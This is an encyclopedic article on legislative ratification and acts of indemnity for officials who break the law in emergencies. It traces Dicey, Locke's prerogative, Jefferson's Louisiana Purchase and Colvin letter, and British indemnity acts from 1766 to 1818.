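# Ex post ratification and acts of indemnity for officials who exceed their legal authority

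## What does it mean to ratify an illegal official act after the fact?

Ex post ratification is a legislature's or electorate's later approval of an act that an official had no legal authority to do. It usually follows an emergency. In the autumn of 1766, British ministers, fearing famine after a failed harvest, banned grain exports by royal order. A statute protected the trade, and Parliament was not sitting to change it. When Parliament met, it passed a law to shield the people who had acted on the order.

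That law was an act of indemnity, a statute that protects officials from civil or criminal liability for unlawful acts already done. It protected the ministers, but it also settled a constitutional point against them, because ministers who need Parliament's forgiveness have conceded that they lacked the power to act. The English jurist A. V. Dicey, in *Introduction to the Study of the Law of the Constitution* (1885), treated the act as the end of any claim by the Crown to make law by proclamation.

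### From the unlawful act to the legislature's answer

Officials need ratification only where the law treats them as ordinary wrongdoers. Under the English rule that Dicey described, everyone who takes part in an unlawful act is personally responsible for it, and an order from a superior, even the King, is no defence. The victim of an unlawful arrest can sue or prosecute both the minister who ordered it and the gaoler who carried it out.

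The official first breaks the law, believing that the act cannot wait for the law to change, and then discloses it. The historian Lucius Wilmerding, whom Gross (2003) quotes in *Chaos and Rules*, explained that under the early American doctrine the official must report the reasons to Congress at once, because Congress is the judge of the act and not "the man who has usurped its decision".

Someone has to establish that the act was illegal. A court may do so, as the U.S. Supreme Court did in 1804 when it held a naval officer, Captain George Little, liable for seizing a ship on presidential orders that went beyond the statute. Otherwise the official has to admit it, and officials tend to hedge. Abraham Lincoln told Congress in 1861 that he had taken his first measures of the Civil War "whether strictly legal or not". In 1766 the Lord Chancellor, Lord Camden, argued at first that necessity had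 made the grain embargo lawful. Campbell's nineteenth-century *Continuation of the Life of Lord Camden Till He Became an Ex-Chancellor* faults him for confusing acts that the law permits in a case of necessity with acts that break the law for the public good. The distinction matters because an official with a valid legal defence does not need forgiveness.

After the admission or finding, the legislature receives a request, which may be a petition from one officer or a bill from a whole government, and then answers it. According to Wilmerding, Congress should investigate first. It then has a duty to approve the act if the official acted honestly and under real pressure, but it may leave the official to suffer the consequences if the official acted "unnecessarily and wantonly". Such conduct is a form of overreach, meaning unlawful official action that the emergency did not require or that went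 further than it required.

Ratification must come from a body that can change the law. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Otis v. Bacon* (1813), a customs collector had detained a ship without statutory authority, and neither instructions from the Secretary of the Treasury nor the President's later confirmation could justify him. One chamber of a legislature is not enough either. Dicey cited an English case in which a libellous document remained a libel although the House of Commons had ordered its publication and then passed a resolution defending its power to do so. The common law did allow the government to adopt some acts without new legislation. In *Gelston v. Hoyt* (1818), the U.S. Supreme Court explained that anyone could seize property for forfeiture to the government at their own risk, and would be justified if the government adopted the seizure and a court condemned the property.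 In such cases the law already made the property forfeit, and the government supplied only the authority that the person seizing it had lacked.

### What each answer does to the act, the official and the victim

A legislature can pass a general statute to deal with past unlawful acts in two ways, and Dicey called both indemnity. Validation treats an unlawful act as if it had been lawful when done, so that its legal effects stand. Parliament did this when it declared marriages valid despite mistakes of form in the weddings. An indemnity in the narrower sense removes the official's liability but may leave the act itself unlawful. If an official unlawfully seizes a warehouse and sells it, the official needs an indemnity to escape a lawsuit, while the buyer needs a validation to keep the building.

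The scope of an indemnity depends on its wording. Many include a good-faith clause, which limits protection to acts done honestly and for the public purpose claimed. Courts in the British system enforce the terms and do not review the policy. Keith's *Responsible Government in the Dominions* (1912) describes a 1907 case from Natal, a British colony in southern Africa, that reached the Privy Council, the final court of appeal for the colonies. The Privy Council declined to consider whether Natal's indemnity act was wise and decided only that it applied. On a further appeal, Keith adds, the judges held the act conclusive and ordered the appellant to pay costs.

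The early United States often used a narrower instrument, the private relief bill, a statute that repaid one named officer for damages a court had awarded against him. Congress passed one for Little in 1807. The court's judgment stood, the victim kept the money, and the Treasury bore the cost. Gross sees a modern counterpart in how the federal government pays, almost automatically by his account, when its officers lose or settle lawsuits over constitutional violations.

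Other forms of forgiveness concern punishment. An amnesty forgives a class of offenders, and a pardon forgives an individual. A pardon ordinarily leaves private claims intact, whereas an amnesty can bar them. A jury may also refuse to convict, and a prosecutor may decline to bring charges, though the prosecutor's decision is not binding for long. Gross also counts the re-election of an official who has openly confessed as ratification, although a vote does not change anyone's legal position.

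| Answer | Does the act become lawful? | Is the official protected? | Can the victim still be paid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | Yes, as if lawful from the start | Usually, since no wrong remains | Only if the statute provides for it |
| Indemnity | Not necessarily | Yes, within the statute's terms | Not by the official, where the statute applies; perhaps from public funds |
| Repayment of damages | No | From the cost, not from the judgment | Yes, through the court's award |
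| Amnesty | No | From punishment; from lawsuits only if the terms say so | Yes, unless the terms bar it |
| Pardon | No | From punishment | Ordinarily yes |
| Decision not to prosecute | No | From trial, while the decision lasts | Yes |
| Re-election | No | Politically | Yes |
| Refusal | No | No | Yes |
| Silence | No | No, though forgiveness may still come | Yes |

The last column assumes that the victim could sue the official to begin with. In the United States today, qualified immunity often prevents such suits, because it protects officials unless they violated clearly established law. Victims could not always sue the government instead, either. In *Gibbons v. United States* (1868), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the government was not liable for the wrongs of its officers and that anyone who deserved redress had to seek it from Congress. Congress has since allowed some of these claims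 by statute. Where the old rule still holds, the victim goes uncompensated if the legislature indemnifies the official without also voting money for the victim.

According to Gross, whether ratification makes an act lawful or only excuses the person who did it depends on the form the legislature chooses. Repaying Little did not legalise the seizure, but a statute or constitutional amendment can bring such conduct within the law. In his view, necessity alone may excuse an official but cannot make an illegal act legal.

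### Three approaches to emergencies

Ratification is part of a wider argument about what law should do in a crisis. Under what Gross calls the "business as usual" approach, ordinary law applies unchanged in an emergency. The classic statement of this approach is *Ex parte Milligan* (1866), in which the U.S. Supreme Court overturned an Indiana civilian's conviction by a military commission during the Civil War. Justice David Davis wrote that the Constitution was law "equally in war and in peace", and that it already gave the government every power it needed to survive. Defenders of this approach worry that governments will use emergency powers, once enacted, in situations further and further from a real emergency. Critics find it naive or hypocritical, since governments facing disaster do what they think they must. They also point out that the Court decided *Milligan* a year after the war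 had ended, and had largely left military trials alone during the fighting.

Accommodation bends or supplements the law so that emergency action counts as lawful and needs no later ratification. Judges can do this by reading existing powers more broadly, as the Supreme Court did in 1934 when it upheld a Minnesota law that gave relief to mortgage debtors during the Great Depression, despite the Constitution's protection of contracts. Legislatures can amend ordinary statutes or write special ones for emergencies. In the 1970s a U.S. Senate committee counted at least 470 significant emergency statutes in force. Presidents have also claimed that their office has its own emergency powers. These methods give officials room to respond while keeping them formally within the law, but Gross objects that governments can manipulate such flexibility and that exceptional powers tend to outlast the crisis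 that produced them.

The third approach, Gross's own extra-legal measures model, holds that officials in extreme cases may act outside the law if they admit it openly and submit to public judgment afterwards. The law does not change, and the official remains in breach of it until the public decides otherwise. The idea comes from the English philosopher John Locke, who used the term "prerogative" for the executive's power to act for the public good without legal authority and sometimes against the law. *Models of extra-legality* (Gross and Ní Aoláin, 2006) distinguishes this model from the view that law has no place in a crisis. Its example of that view is Dean Acheson, a former U.S. Secretary of State, who said of the 1962 naval quarantine of Cuba that the survival of states "is not a matter of law". Unlike Acheson's view, Gross's model requires officials to confess, after which they may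 have to pay damages or go to prison.

One can accept ratification without accepting Gross's model. Dicey was among the firmest defenders of the rule of law, yet acts of indemnity did not trouble him much, because they are themselves laws. A parliament that forgives by statute is still legislating, unlike a government that suspends the law on its own authority.

### Forgiveness afterwards and power in advance

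A power granted in advance makes the act lawful when the official does it. One of Dicey's examples is an 1881 statute that allowed the government in Ireland to imprison people on suspicion. A warrant from the Lord Lieutenant, the Crown's representative there, was conclusive proof of whatever it alleged. No official could therefore be liable for an arrest made in due form, "however groundless or malicious", and the prisoner never had a claim for a later statute to cancel.

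In 1794 the British Parliament temporarily suspended habeas corpus, the court order that makes a jailer justify a detention. The suspension let ministers hold people suspected of treason without trial, but it did not make an unlawful arrest lawful. Once it lapsed, the officials responsible would have been open to lawsuits and prosecutions, so Parliament protected them with a separate act of indemnity in 1801. A legislature can also grant a new power and indemnify past acts in the same statute. An Irish act of 1796, listed in the Ulster Historical Foundation's statute database, gave the government power to ban exports of bread and biscuit when grain was expensive and indemnified those who had already stopped them.

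Authorizing an act in advance and ratifying it afterward place the risk on different people. A legislature that grants power in advance has to imagine the emergency, and if it guesses badly, much of the burden falls on the people whom officials later harm. If it waits, it can judge a particular act on known facts, but until then the official bears the risk that it will refuse to ratify the act. Dicey called the relief officials could expect from a future indemnity "prospective and uncertain", because public suspicion of gross abuse might turn Parliament against them.

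He also saw that the expectation of indemnity could become strong enough to work like a grant of power. Suspending habeas corpus would fail in its purpose, he thought, unless officials felt assured of protection for technical breaches of the law committed in good faith. Because everyone knew that an indemnity would probably follow, the suspension and indemnity statutes together gave the executive arbitrary powers that neither explicitly conferred. Gross instead emphasizes that an official who cannot be sure of forgiveness has a reason to hesitate. The central question is whether the chance of later forgiveness restrains officials or encourages them to overreach, and the answer must depend a good deal on how often legislatures refuse. The question now extends to artificial intelligence, because an official might have only hours to stop a system from causing a catastrophe and find that no statute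 authorizes the intervention.

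## Can an official be right to break the law? Locke's answer and Jefferson's

A legislature that forgives an official for breaking the law accepts that the official may have been right to do so. John Locke made the classic argument for this view in "Of Prerogative", chapter 14 of his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). Thomas Jefferson adopted much of Locke's argument and added that the official must seek approval afterwards.

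### Locke's case for acting against the law

Locke begins by observing that legislators cannot foresee everything the community will need. In some countries they do not sit all the time, and a large assembly is too slow for urgent business. Even a good law will do harm in some cases if officials apply it rigidly. In Locke's example, the law protects an innocent man's house, but pulling it down may stop a fire next door from spreading. Locke expects the executive to fill gaps in the law only until the legislature "can conveniently be assembled" to deal with the matter, but the problem of rigidity is permanent because any general rule will fit some cases badly.

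Locke bases the need for prerogative on what he calls a fundamental law of nature and government, that all members of society are to be preserved as far as possible. Ordinary laws give way to it. He justifies the power to pardon on the same ground, since a person may break the law by an action that deserves a reward. But in this chapter the ruler pardons the subject, and Locke describes no institution that pardons the ruler.

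Locke judges a claimed prerogative by whether its use tends to the good or the harm of the people. He thinks this test will "easily decide that question", which is optimistic, because rulers and people are most likely to quarrel when the public good is unclear. He also thinks that people seldom look closely while a ruler behaves tolerably well. In his account of English history, the wisest princes had the largest prerogative because their subjects could see their aims and overlooked small mistakes.

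Locke also defines prerogative as the people's permission for rulers to act where the law is silent, or against its letter, together with "their acquiescing in it when so done". That last phrase is the nearest he comes to ex post ratification, but silence counts as acquiescence, and the ruler does not have to confess or put the act to a vote.

The people can also take prerogative away. Locke supposes that early rulers governed almost entirely by discretion, as fathers govern families. When weak princes began to use that discretion for private ends, the people passed laws to limit it. He denies that such laws rob the ruler of anything, because no ruler ever had a right to harm the people. But if prerogative includes acting against the letter of the law, a ruler in an emergency might claim to override even a law that the people had made to restrain prerogative. Locke does not settle whether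 the ruler could do so. His history suggests that the restraint should hold, although any law may have to yield if his example of the fire applies here too.

Locke repeats a saying that the reigns of good princes are the most dangerous to liberty, because their successors treat what a good ruler did for the public as precedent and claim the same power as a right. He says this has often led to conflict, and sometimes to public disorder, before the people recovered the liberty they had lost.

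### Is revolution the only remedy?

Locke says there is "no judge on earth" between an executive who holds prerogative and a legislature that depends on him to call it into session. The people may then "appeal to heaven", by which he means they may use force. In a later chapter, which Teaching American History reprints, Locke writes that a conquered people with no court to hear them may appeal to heaven as Jephthah did. In the Bible, Jephthah calls on God to judge between Israel and the Ammonites, then goes to war with the Ammonites. Locke does not expect constant rebellion, because people will not act until the majority feels the harm and is weary of it.

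Gross objects that this leaves revolution as the public's only remedy for a suspect use of prerogative, and calls that "a tall order". The objection goes too far as a reading of Locke, because the people in his history answered abuse with legislation, without first having to overthrow anyone. Locke's passage about having no judge on earth concerns a king who decides whether parliament meets, so it applies less directly to a legislature that meets on dates fixed by law.

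Other scholars defend Locke on different grounds. De Wilde (2010), in *Locke and the State of Exception*, rejects the complaint that Locke has no idea of accountability, pointing out that Locke makes a ruler's breach of trust one of the main reasons for dissolving a government. Feldman, in *Schmitt, Locke, and the Limits of Liberalism*, thinks Gross exaggerates the difference between his own view and Locke's, since Gross accepts even re-election as a form of ratification and the people in Locke's account also judge what the ruler has done.

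But none of these remedies deals well with a single unlawful act. A new statute restrains the next ruler, and rebellion makes sense only against serious or repeated abuse. Neither settles whether the officer was right to pull down the demolished house, or who should pay its owner. De Wilde concedes that Locke's standards are "soft guarantees" that no judge can enforce, and that a right of resistance hardly seems a practical solution in a modern democracy.

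### Inside the constitution or outside the law?

Scholars also disagree about whether prerogative comes from the constitution or from somewhere else. If the constitution grants it, an official who uses it properly has acted lawfully and needs no forgiveness; otherwise, the official has broken the law and remains answerable for it.

The political scientist Carl Friedrich, whom Gross cites, held that prerogative was exceptional but legal, a power inherent in the constitutional order. David Weaver and Lee Ward likewise argue that the constitution authorizes the executive to act outside ordinary law. John McCormick and Vicente Medina, in Feldman's account, compare Locke's executive to a Roman dictator, whom the republic appointed for a limited time to save the existing order. The comparison is imperfect because in the Roman model one body decided that an emergency existed and appointed someone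 else to handle it, whereas Locke's executive both decides that an emergency exists and handles it.

By contrast, Ross Corbett and Clement Fatovic treat prerogative as a natural power not subject to constitutional limits. Corbett holds that it existed before government and survives under a constitution because no constitution can provide for everything. Locke's text has passages that support both readings. He says that the executive has the right "by the common law of nature", but also that the people left this power in the prince's hands to be used for their good.

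De Wilde thinks both camps look for the limits on prerogative in the wrong place, because Locke looks for them mainly in natural law. An executive may set aside man-made law but remains bound by the duty to preserve society and its members. Locke's example, from an earlier chapter, is a military commander who can order a soldier to march up to a cannon's mouth and put him to death for refusing, yet cannot take his money. The soldier's obedience serves the purpose for which the commander has power, but taking his money does not. On this reading, Gross is wrong to call Locke's prerogative extra-legal.

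De Wilde finds two further standards in Locke. The necessity must be evident to everyone, an idea he traces to medieval writers who held that a king had to repay any emergency tax he had not spent on defence. The ruler must also honour the people's trust. De Wilde writes that after September 11, 2001, the Bush administration used both standards against its critics by asking for trust and insisting that there was no alternative, and he does not claim that the standards work well in practice. He also faults Locke for overlooking what makes an emergency exceptional, since Locke's examples of prerogative include routine matters such as deciding when parliament should meet.

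Feldman places the people at the "threshold" of the constitution. They remain inside the constitutional order if they judge that the ruler used prerogative properly, and they step outside it to resist if they find abuse. Their legal position therefore depends on a judgment they make after the ruler has acted. This resembles ratification, except that no constitution sets a procedure for making the judgment or a test for when the people have made it.

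For an official facing a lawsuit, de Wilde's distinction matters most. An act can be right under natural law and still violate a statute, and a court will ordinarily apply the statute. So the official may need the legislature's help even if Locke's argument is correct.

### Jefferson and the Louisiana Purchase

Like Locke, Jefferson accepted that officials must sometimes break the law for the public good. According to Gross, Locke assumes that the people have agreed to this in advance, tacitly and in general terms, while Jefferson wanted them to approve the particular act explicitly afterward.

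Jefferson worked out the idea in the summer of 1803. American diplomats had gone to France to buy New Orleans and perhaps the Floridas. Napoleon offered them all of Louisiana, and they agreed almost at once, without authority. The price of $15 million was larger than the annual federal budget, and the purchase roughly doubled the size of the country. Jefferson believed that the Constitution did not allow the federal government to hold foreign territory, let alone bring foreign peoples into the Union. In *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to John Breckinridge* (1803), he told his floor leader in the Senate that the executive had "done an act beyond the Constitution".

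Jefferson wanted Congress to approve the treaty and pay for it, then ask the nation for a constitutional amendment confirming what had been done. Members who approved it would also be "risking themselves like faithful servants", since they had no more power under the Constitution than he did. A statute would not have been enough, because the obstacle was the Constitution itself.

Jefferson called the nation's expected approval an "act of indemnity" and thought it would strengthen the Constitution "by more strongly marking out its lines". This is a possible answer to Locke's worry about good princes. A president who admits that he lacked a power, and asks forgiveness for a single purchase, does not pass a claim to that power on to his successors, as he would if he had asserted it. They would have to ask forgiveness themselves.

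In the same letter Jefferson compared the government to a guardian who invests a ward's money in neighbouring land. When the ward comes of age, the guardian explains that he acted for the ward's good and claims no right to bind him. The ward may disavow the purchase, and the guardian must then "get out of the scrape" as best he can. The comparison conveys the official's risk, but it makes refusal look easier than it was, because disavowing the purchase would have been very difficult once the United States had paid France and taken possession. It also leaves out the perhaps 100,000 people already living in Louisiana, including enslaved people and Native Americans. The plan did not require their approval, although the purchase decided who would govern them.

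Jefferson made these admissions privately. Six days later he told James Madison, his Secretary of State, that the less they said about the constitutional difficulties the better, and that whatever was needed to overcome them should be done silently. The history page *August 18, 1803* reproduces the passage. He explained why that September in *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to Wilson Carey Nicholas* (1803). American ministers in Europe had warned that France would declare the treaty void if given the least opening, so he wanted Congress to act with as little debate as possible, especially on the constitutional point.

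Yet in the same letter Jefferson warned forcefully against stretching the Constitution. He wrote that he would rather ask the nation for more power than assume it by an interpretation that made federal power boundless, and he urged his allies not to make the Constitution "a blank paper by construction". He then added that he would acquiesce if they disagreed. They could rely on the constitutional argument for the purchase that his Treasury Secretary, Albert Gallatin, had already made in his *Memorandum on Louisiana Purchase* of January 1803. Congress approved and paid for the purchase, and no amendment followed.

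Louisiana is therefore a poor example of Jefferson's own doctrine. Congress approved the purchase, but the administration never publicly admitted a breach of the Constitution or asked the nation to forgive one. The result was the kind of acquiescence Locke had described. Jefferson had a serious reason to keep quiet, because an open confession in August might have lost him the treaty. That reason became much weaker once the United States had possession of the territory, and he could still have asked for the amendment then.

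### Munitions, arrests and a hypothetical purchase

Jefferson's purchase of munitions in 1807 is a better example. In June a British frigate, the *Leopard*, attacked the American warship *Chesapeake* off the coast of Virginia. War seemed likely, the country was short of military supplies, and Congress was in recess. Jefferson spent money that Congress had not appropriated and later asked it to approve the expense. In the message that Gross quotes, he explained that waiting for legal authority "would have lost occasions which might not be retrieved". He trusted that Congress would approve what it would have done itself if it had been sitting. It did, with general agreement across the parties. The case was also easy because Congress undoubtedly had power over the subject and no particular person had been wronged.

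General James Wilkinson's actions in New Orleans were harder to defend. He had seized suspected members of a conspiracy led by Aaron Burr, the former Vice President, and sent them to the seat of government, although the law gave them a right to trial in the territory. In *To Governor William C. C. Claiborne* (1807), Jefferson reassured the governor of the Orleans Territory that on great occasions every good officer must be ready to go beyond "the strict line of law". He wrote that the officer's motives would justify him as far as he had any discretion, provided he did not act on private feelings. Jefferson predicted that the public would support the arrests and deportations if they were limited to Burr and offenders like him, several of whom he named.

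No court had convicted these men when he wrote. His prediction shows a weakness in using public approval as a test, since the public may approve of an unnecessary arrest because it dislikes the prisoner.

Jefferson gave his fullest account in *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to John B. Colvin* (1810). Colvin, who was writing Wilkinson's memoirs, had asked whether officers in positions of high trust sometimes have a duty to act beyond their legal authority. Jefferson answered that obeying written law is a high duty, "but it is not the highest", because a nation destroyed by scrupulous obedience would lose its laws too. He cited George Washington, who fired cannon at a citizen's house at the Battle of Germantown and levelled the suburbs of Yorktown. He also cited a governor of Virginia who took horses, provisions and even men by force to hold an army together.

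Jefferson then gave a hypothetical case in which survival was not at stake. Suppose that in the autumn of 1805, three weeks before Congress was due to meet, the President could have bought the Floridas for a reasonable price but had no appropriation. Respect for the law and the short delay were strong reasons to wait. But suppose he also knew that a congressman like John Randolph, a leading opponent of Jefferson's, would drag out the proceedings until spring, and that the seller would have changed its mind by then. Jefferson wrote that the President ought to buy in that case and trust Congress to forgive him.

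This goes beyond Locke's argument about speed and foresight. Locke's executive acts because the legislature is absent or could not have anticipated the problem. Here Congress is about to meet, and the President acts to bypass a member who would use its procedures to delay him. An official who may break the law whenever opponents would obstruct a good bargain has a much wider licence than one who may do so only to save the country.

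Jefferson insisted that people judge an officer like Wilkinson by the information he had at the time, "correct and incorrect". Wilkinson had expected Burr's force to come down the river and a British fleet to come from the sea, though there was never any danger from a British fleet and Burr's force collapsed before it reached the Mississippi. The principle is fair to officials who decide under pressure, but it makes the case for approval depend heavily on their own account of what they believed. Some of Jefferson's other reasons for denying the prisoners a local trial are worrying because they describe ordinary features of a trial, such as the slowness of the law, lawyers who supported the accused and uncertainty about what juries would do.

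Jefferson limited the doctrine to people with great responsibilities, acting when the nation's safety "or some of its very high interests" were at stake. The last phrase is broad enough to cover the Florida purchase. He excluded minor officials, trifling consequences and cases in which there was time to act legally, because there the example of breaking the law would do more harm than the law's defects. He admitted that the line might be hard to draw and said that the officer must draw it at his own peril. Two centuries later, according to *A Theory of Republican Prerogative* (2015), writers who favoured extralegal power had still not carefully addressed when an executive may use it.

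Jefferson ended by reminding Colvin that the letter was for his eyes only. Its modern editor thinks Jefferson probably expected his words to reach print anyway, given the book Colvin was writing.

### How widely did early Americans share the doctrine?

The historian Wilmerding, who set out the early American doctrine of immediate disclosure and judgment by Congress, believed that all the country's early statesmen accepted it. Gross reports some of his evidence. When the House of Representatives debated Wilkinson's conduct in 1807, members of all parties practically agreed that an illegal suspension of habeas corpus could be right in some circumstances. Madison had made a similar argument about the Constitutional Convention. He denied that it had exceeded its powers, but maintained that even if it had, the country should adopt its proposal, provided the proposal would serve the people's happiness.

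Fatovic's history of the idea reaches a compatible conclusion, that the founders of liberal constitutional thought, from Locke onward, endorsed extralegal action in genuine emergencies and relied on leaders' virtue to moderate it. Abbott (2010), reviewing the book in *Law, Emergencies, and the Constitution*, rejects Fatovic's further claim that presidents have, and should have, such a prerogative. Friedrich's reading raises a separate doubt, because if early Americans understood prerogative as a legal power for exceptional times, their praise for it does not show that they approved of breaking the law.

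Supporters of the doctrine described two versions of it. In Wilmerding's, Congress has a duty to approve an honest and necessary act, so a deserving officer has something close to a claim to approval. In Jefferson's, the officer is like a guardian whose ward may disavow even a good bargain. Jefferson seems to have held both views, since he told Colvin that citizens were "bound to judge" an officer by the circumstances in which he had acted. A duty to approve is fairer to officers, who otherwise depend on politics. General Andrew Jackson, for example, waited twenty-nine years for Congress to repay a fine. But the duty also gives any officer who can tell a convincing story about necessity less reason to fear refusal.

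### Necessary and still wrong

Jefferson never quite explained why an officer who obeys a higher law should have to risk anything. He wrote that the governor who seized the horses "was justified", and if so, the governor would seem to need no forgiveness. Gross draws on two later thinkers who offer an explanation.

The German sociologist Max Weber contrasted an ethic of ultimate ends, which holds to principle regardless of the consequences, with an ethic of responsibility, which requires leaders to answer for results. Political leaders must be prepared to violate even fundamental principles when the good of the community truly demands it, though they may still face consequences for doing so.

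The American political theorist Michael Walzer called this the problem of dirty hands. A private person of good character would refuse to commit the wrong, while an unscrupulous politician would commit it and pretend to have done nothing wrong. Walzer's moral politician, whom he said one recognizes "by his dirty hands", does what is needed to avert disaster and openly admits that it was wrong.

One objection is that if the act was the best one available, it seems perverse to blame the official for doing it. Locke's burning street suggests a reply. Pulling down the house may have been the right decision, but the owner did nothing to deserve the loss, and the benefit to his neighbours does not cancel it. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued more generally that someone who breaks a rule for good reasons may still have a duty to make reparation.

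Gross uses two questions from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum to explain how Locke differs from Weber and Walzer: the "obvious question" of what to do, and the "tragic question" of whether any available choice is free from serious wrong. For Locke, an act that serves the public good is right in every respect, so answering the first question also answers the second. Weber and Walzer treat the questions separately, which explains how officials can owe the public an account of something they were right to do. But according to Gross, neither of them says who should decide the consequences, and he gives that decision to the public.

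The argument from dirty hands fits some illegal acts better than others. Buying gunpowder without an appropriation is illegal but hardly immoral, whereas torturing a prisoner to find a bomb is a grave moral wrong whether or not a statute forbids it. Congress can fix nearly everything wrong with the gunpowder purchase by approving the expense. It can also protect the torturer from prison and lawsuits, but the prisoner has still been wronged and may still be owed compensation.

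## What did British acts of indemnity do, and whom did they protect?

British acts of indemnity protected ministers, magistrates and their agents. Those passed in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries generally gave nothing to the people the officials had harmed. Most followed a riot, a rebellion or a suspension of habeas corpus, but the act that did most to settle the constitutional position concerned grain.

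### The grain embargo of 1766

In February 1766, Parliament had banned grain exports for a limited time. By the autumn that ban had lapsed, the harvest had failed and food prices were rising fast. The prime minister, Lord Chatham, was ill in bed at Bath. According to the *Continuation of the Life of Lord Camden Till He Became an Ex-Chancellor*, Camden recommended that the King stop exports by an order in council, and Chatham agreed by letter. The situation was close to Locke's model case, in which the ruler fills a gap in the law until the legislature can meet.

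The embargo was popular, and controversy began only when ministers defended it. Camden told the Lords that necessity made it "not only excusable, but legal", and so a judge who found the necessity proved could declare the embargo lawful. On his account, the Crown could do whatever the safety of the state required while Parliament was in recess, and the worst that could follow was a "forty days' tyranny".

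This was an awkward speech for Camden, who had made his name as a judge by ruling against general warrants. Lord Temple reminded him that juries under his guidance had put a very high price on an hour of English liberty. If the Crown could set statutes aside, Temple said, "you cannot be sure of either liberty or law for forty minutes". The dispute had practical consequences for a merchant whose cargo customs officers had stopped. If Camden was right, the merchant had never had a claim; otherwise he could sue until Parliament passed a law to prevent it, and ministers would have to ask for that law.

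The opposition used the indemnity bill to win the argument over whether the embargo was legal. The first draft protected the officers who had enforced the embargo but not the ministers who had advised it, and its preamble did not fully admit that the order was illegal. Parliament extended the protection to the ministers in order to broaden the admission of illegality. In the final preamble, it conceded that the law could not justify the order but declared that an act of Parliament ought to do so, because the public had needed the order so badly.

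A later act used the same formula to indemnify everyone concerned in "advising or carrying into Execution" another set of orders about grain, according to a March 1791 notice in The Gazette, the government's official newspaper.

### The acts that followed suspensions of habeas corpus

In 1766 Parliament forgave a single order whose contents were known, but after a suspension of habeas corpus it had to forgive an unknown number of arrests and searches by people it could not name. Parliament passed the 1801 act at the end of a series of wartime suspensions and made it reach back about eight years. Sir Samuel Romilly, a law reformer and former Solicitor General, later complained that the act had reversed judgments that injured people had already won and made people pay double costs for lawsuits that had been legal when they began them. Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, reports his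 speech.

The act's supporters argued that secrecy was needed to protect wartime informants. Some of the government's informants had reported on people said to be corresponding with the enemy, and were themselves within the enemy's reach. A minister who had to defend an arrest in court might have had to expose them. Romilly thought the act unjust but accepted that this danger had been real.

An act of indemnity could also concern a single prisoner. After Waterloo, British ministers sent Napoleon to St Helena without letting him land in England, because they feared an application for habeas corpus. *Imperial Incarceration* (Lobban 2021) describes the 1816 act that deemed Napoleon a prisoner of war and indemnified those who had held him until then.

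The fullest surviving argument about these acts concerned the indemnity that followed the suspension of habeas corpus in 1817. After riots at Spa Fields in London and an attack on the Prince Regent, ministers told Parliament that revolutionaries were plotting under cover of a campaign for parliamentary reform. Parliament suspended habeas corpus in March, although the country was at peace, and later renewed the suspension. Ministers gave up the power slightly early, at the start of the 1818 session, and then asked for an indemnity. It covered acts done since 26 January 1817, more than five weeks before the suspension began. Romilly said nobody had ever explained the date.

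The bill cancelled all lawsuits and prosecutions over the arrest of suspected traitors, the dispersal of tumultuous meetings, and related seizures of arms and papers. It protected anyone who had done, ordered or advised these things. People who sued anyway would again owe double costs.

### Why would a lawful detention need an indemnity?

Some members thought that Parliament was bound to protect ministers for using the extraordinary powers it had given them. Romilly disagreed, arguing that a minister who detained someone under the Suspension Act had acted lawfully and needed no further protection. Ministers had needed an indemnity when they imposed a grain embargo without authority, he said, but nobody had ever proposed one for an embargo that Parliament had approved beforehand. So the 1818 bill could only be for acts that the Suspension Act did not authorise, and ministers had not said what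 those were.

The Solicitor General replied that ministers could easily justify themselves, but only by exposing informants to whom they had promised secrecy. Magistrates, however, might have done things in a time of alarm that they "could not entirely justify in a court of law", he said. Hansard records an example from the Attorney General. On the morning in June 1817 when armed men from Derbyshire set out to join allies near Nottingham, officers searched Francis Ward's house in Nottingham for weapons and found none. The Attorney General conceded that the search was, strictly speaking, illegal.

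Lord Sidmouth, the Home Secretary, weakened the argument from secrecy when he told the Lords that avoiding disclosure was not his reason for wanting the bill. He said he would never have betrayed his informants, whatever the consequences for himself, and that their names would have been safe without the bill. According to Hansard, he also insisted that no case of imprisonment gave him the slightest cause for self-reproach.

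The Lords then changed the bill's stated purpose by adding words to the preamble admitting that some of the acts "may not be strictly justifiable in law" but had served the public safety. Lord Lansdowne, an opposition leader, objected that until then ministers had relied only on the need to keep evidence secret, and that no report before the House described any illegal act. The 1818 indemnity now contained an admission, as in 1766, but a much less useful one, because it conceded only that someone might have broken the law and did not identify an illegal order as the embargo act had.

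The Lord Chancellor had imagined a magistrate who helped to disperse 11,000 people at Manchester and then faced 11,000 lawsuits. Lord Auckland answered that existing law already allowed magistrates to be sued for only six months, so the Manchester magistrates were safe. Hansard records no reply to him on this point.

### The precedents and the petitions

The Attorney General told the Commons that an indemnity had followed every suspension of habeas corpus but one. He cited the suspensions after the Revolution of 1688 and the Jacobite rebellion of 1745, after which Parliament passed two indemnity acts because magistrates had kept arresting people after the first act's closing date. He also cited indemnities passed without a suspension, including the one for magistrates who had put down the London riots of 1780.

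Romilly used the same history to argue that suspending habeas corpus and granting indemnity were unrelated. The rebellions of 1715 and 1745 had led to both because the country was in a civil war and officials had seized property and broken other laws to defend it. Those officials would have needed an indemnity even without a suspension. Parliament suspended habeas corpus over Bishop Atterbury's conspiracy in 1722, and partially during the American war, without passing an indemnity afterwards. In 1780 it passed an indemnity although nobody had suspended habeas corpus in Britain. That left 1801 as the only true precedent, and Sir Matthew Ridley pointed out that the ministers now relying on it had created it.

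Romilly had the stronger argument. The Attorney General's list showed that Parliament had often forgiven officials after real fighting, so it matters whether there was any in 1817. The Derbyshire rising was small, and Lansdowne said that one magistrate, one colonel, one sergeant and eighteen men had put it down.

Ministers denied that Parliament was forgiving blindly, since secret committees of both Houses had examined their papers. The Lords' committee had found that ministers had made every arrest on sworn information. Critics thought little of these committees. Members of the Commons had chosen their committee by ballot, and Romilly said that 97 of the 103 lists cast were in the same handwriting. Ministers sat on the Commons committee themselves and supplied its evidence. Neither House let its committee examine the petitions that former prisoners had sent in.

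Those petitions were the best evidence available of the conduct the bill would cover. Romilly said that the Commons had discussed eleven of them in one night, and that ministers had disputed facts in only three. Two Warrington booksellers, accused only of publishing a libel, complained that magistrates had searched their houses, put them in irons and set them to hard labour before any trial. William Ogden, aged 74, said that his jailer's heavy irons had given him a hernia. A minister replied that Ogden had had the hernia for twenty years and had left prison cured.

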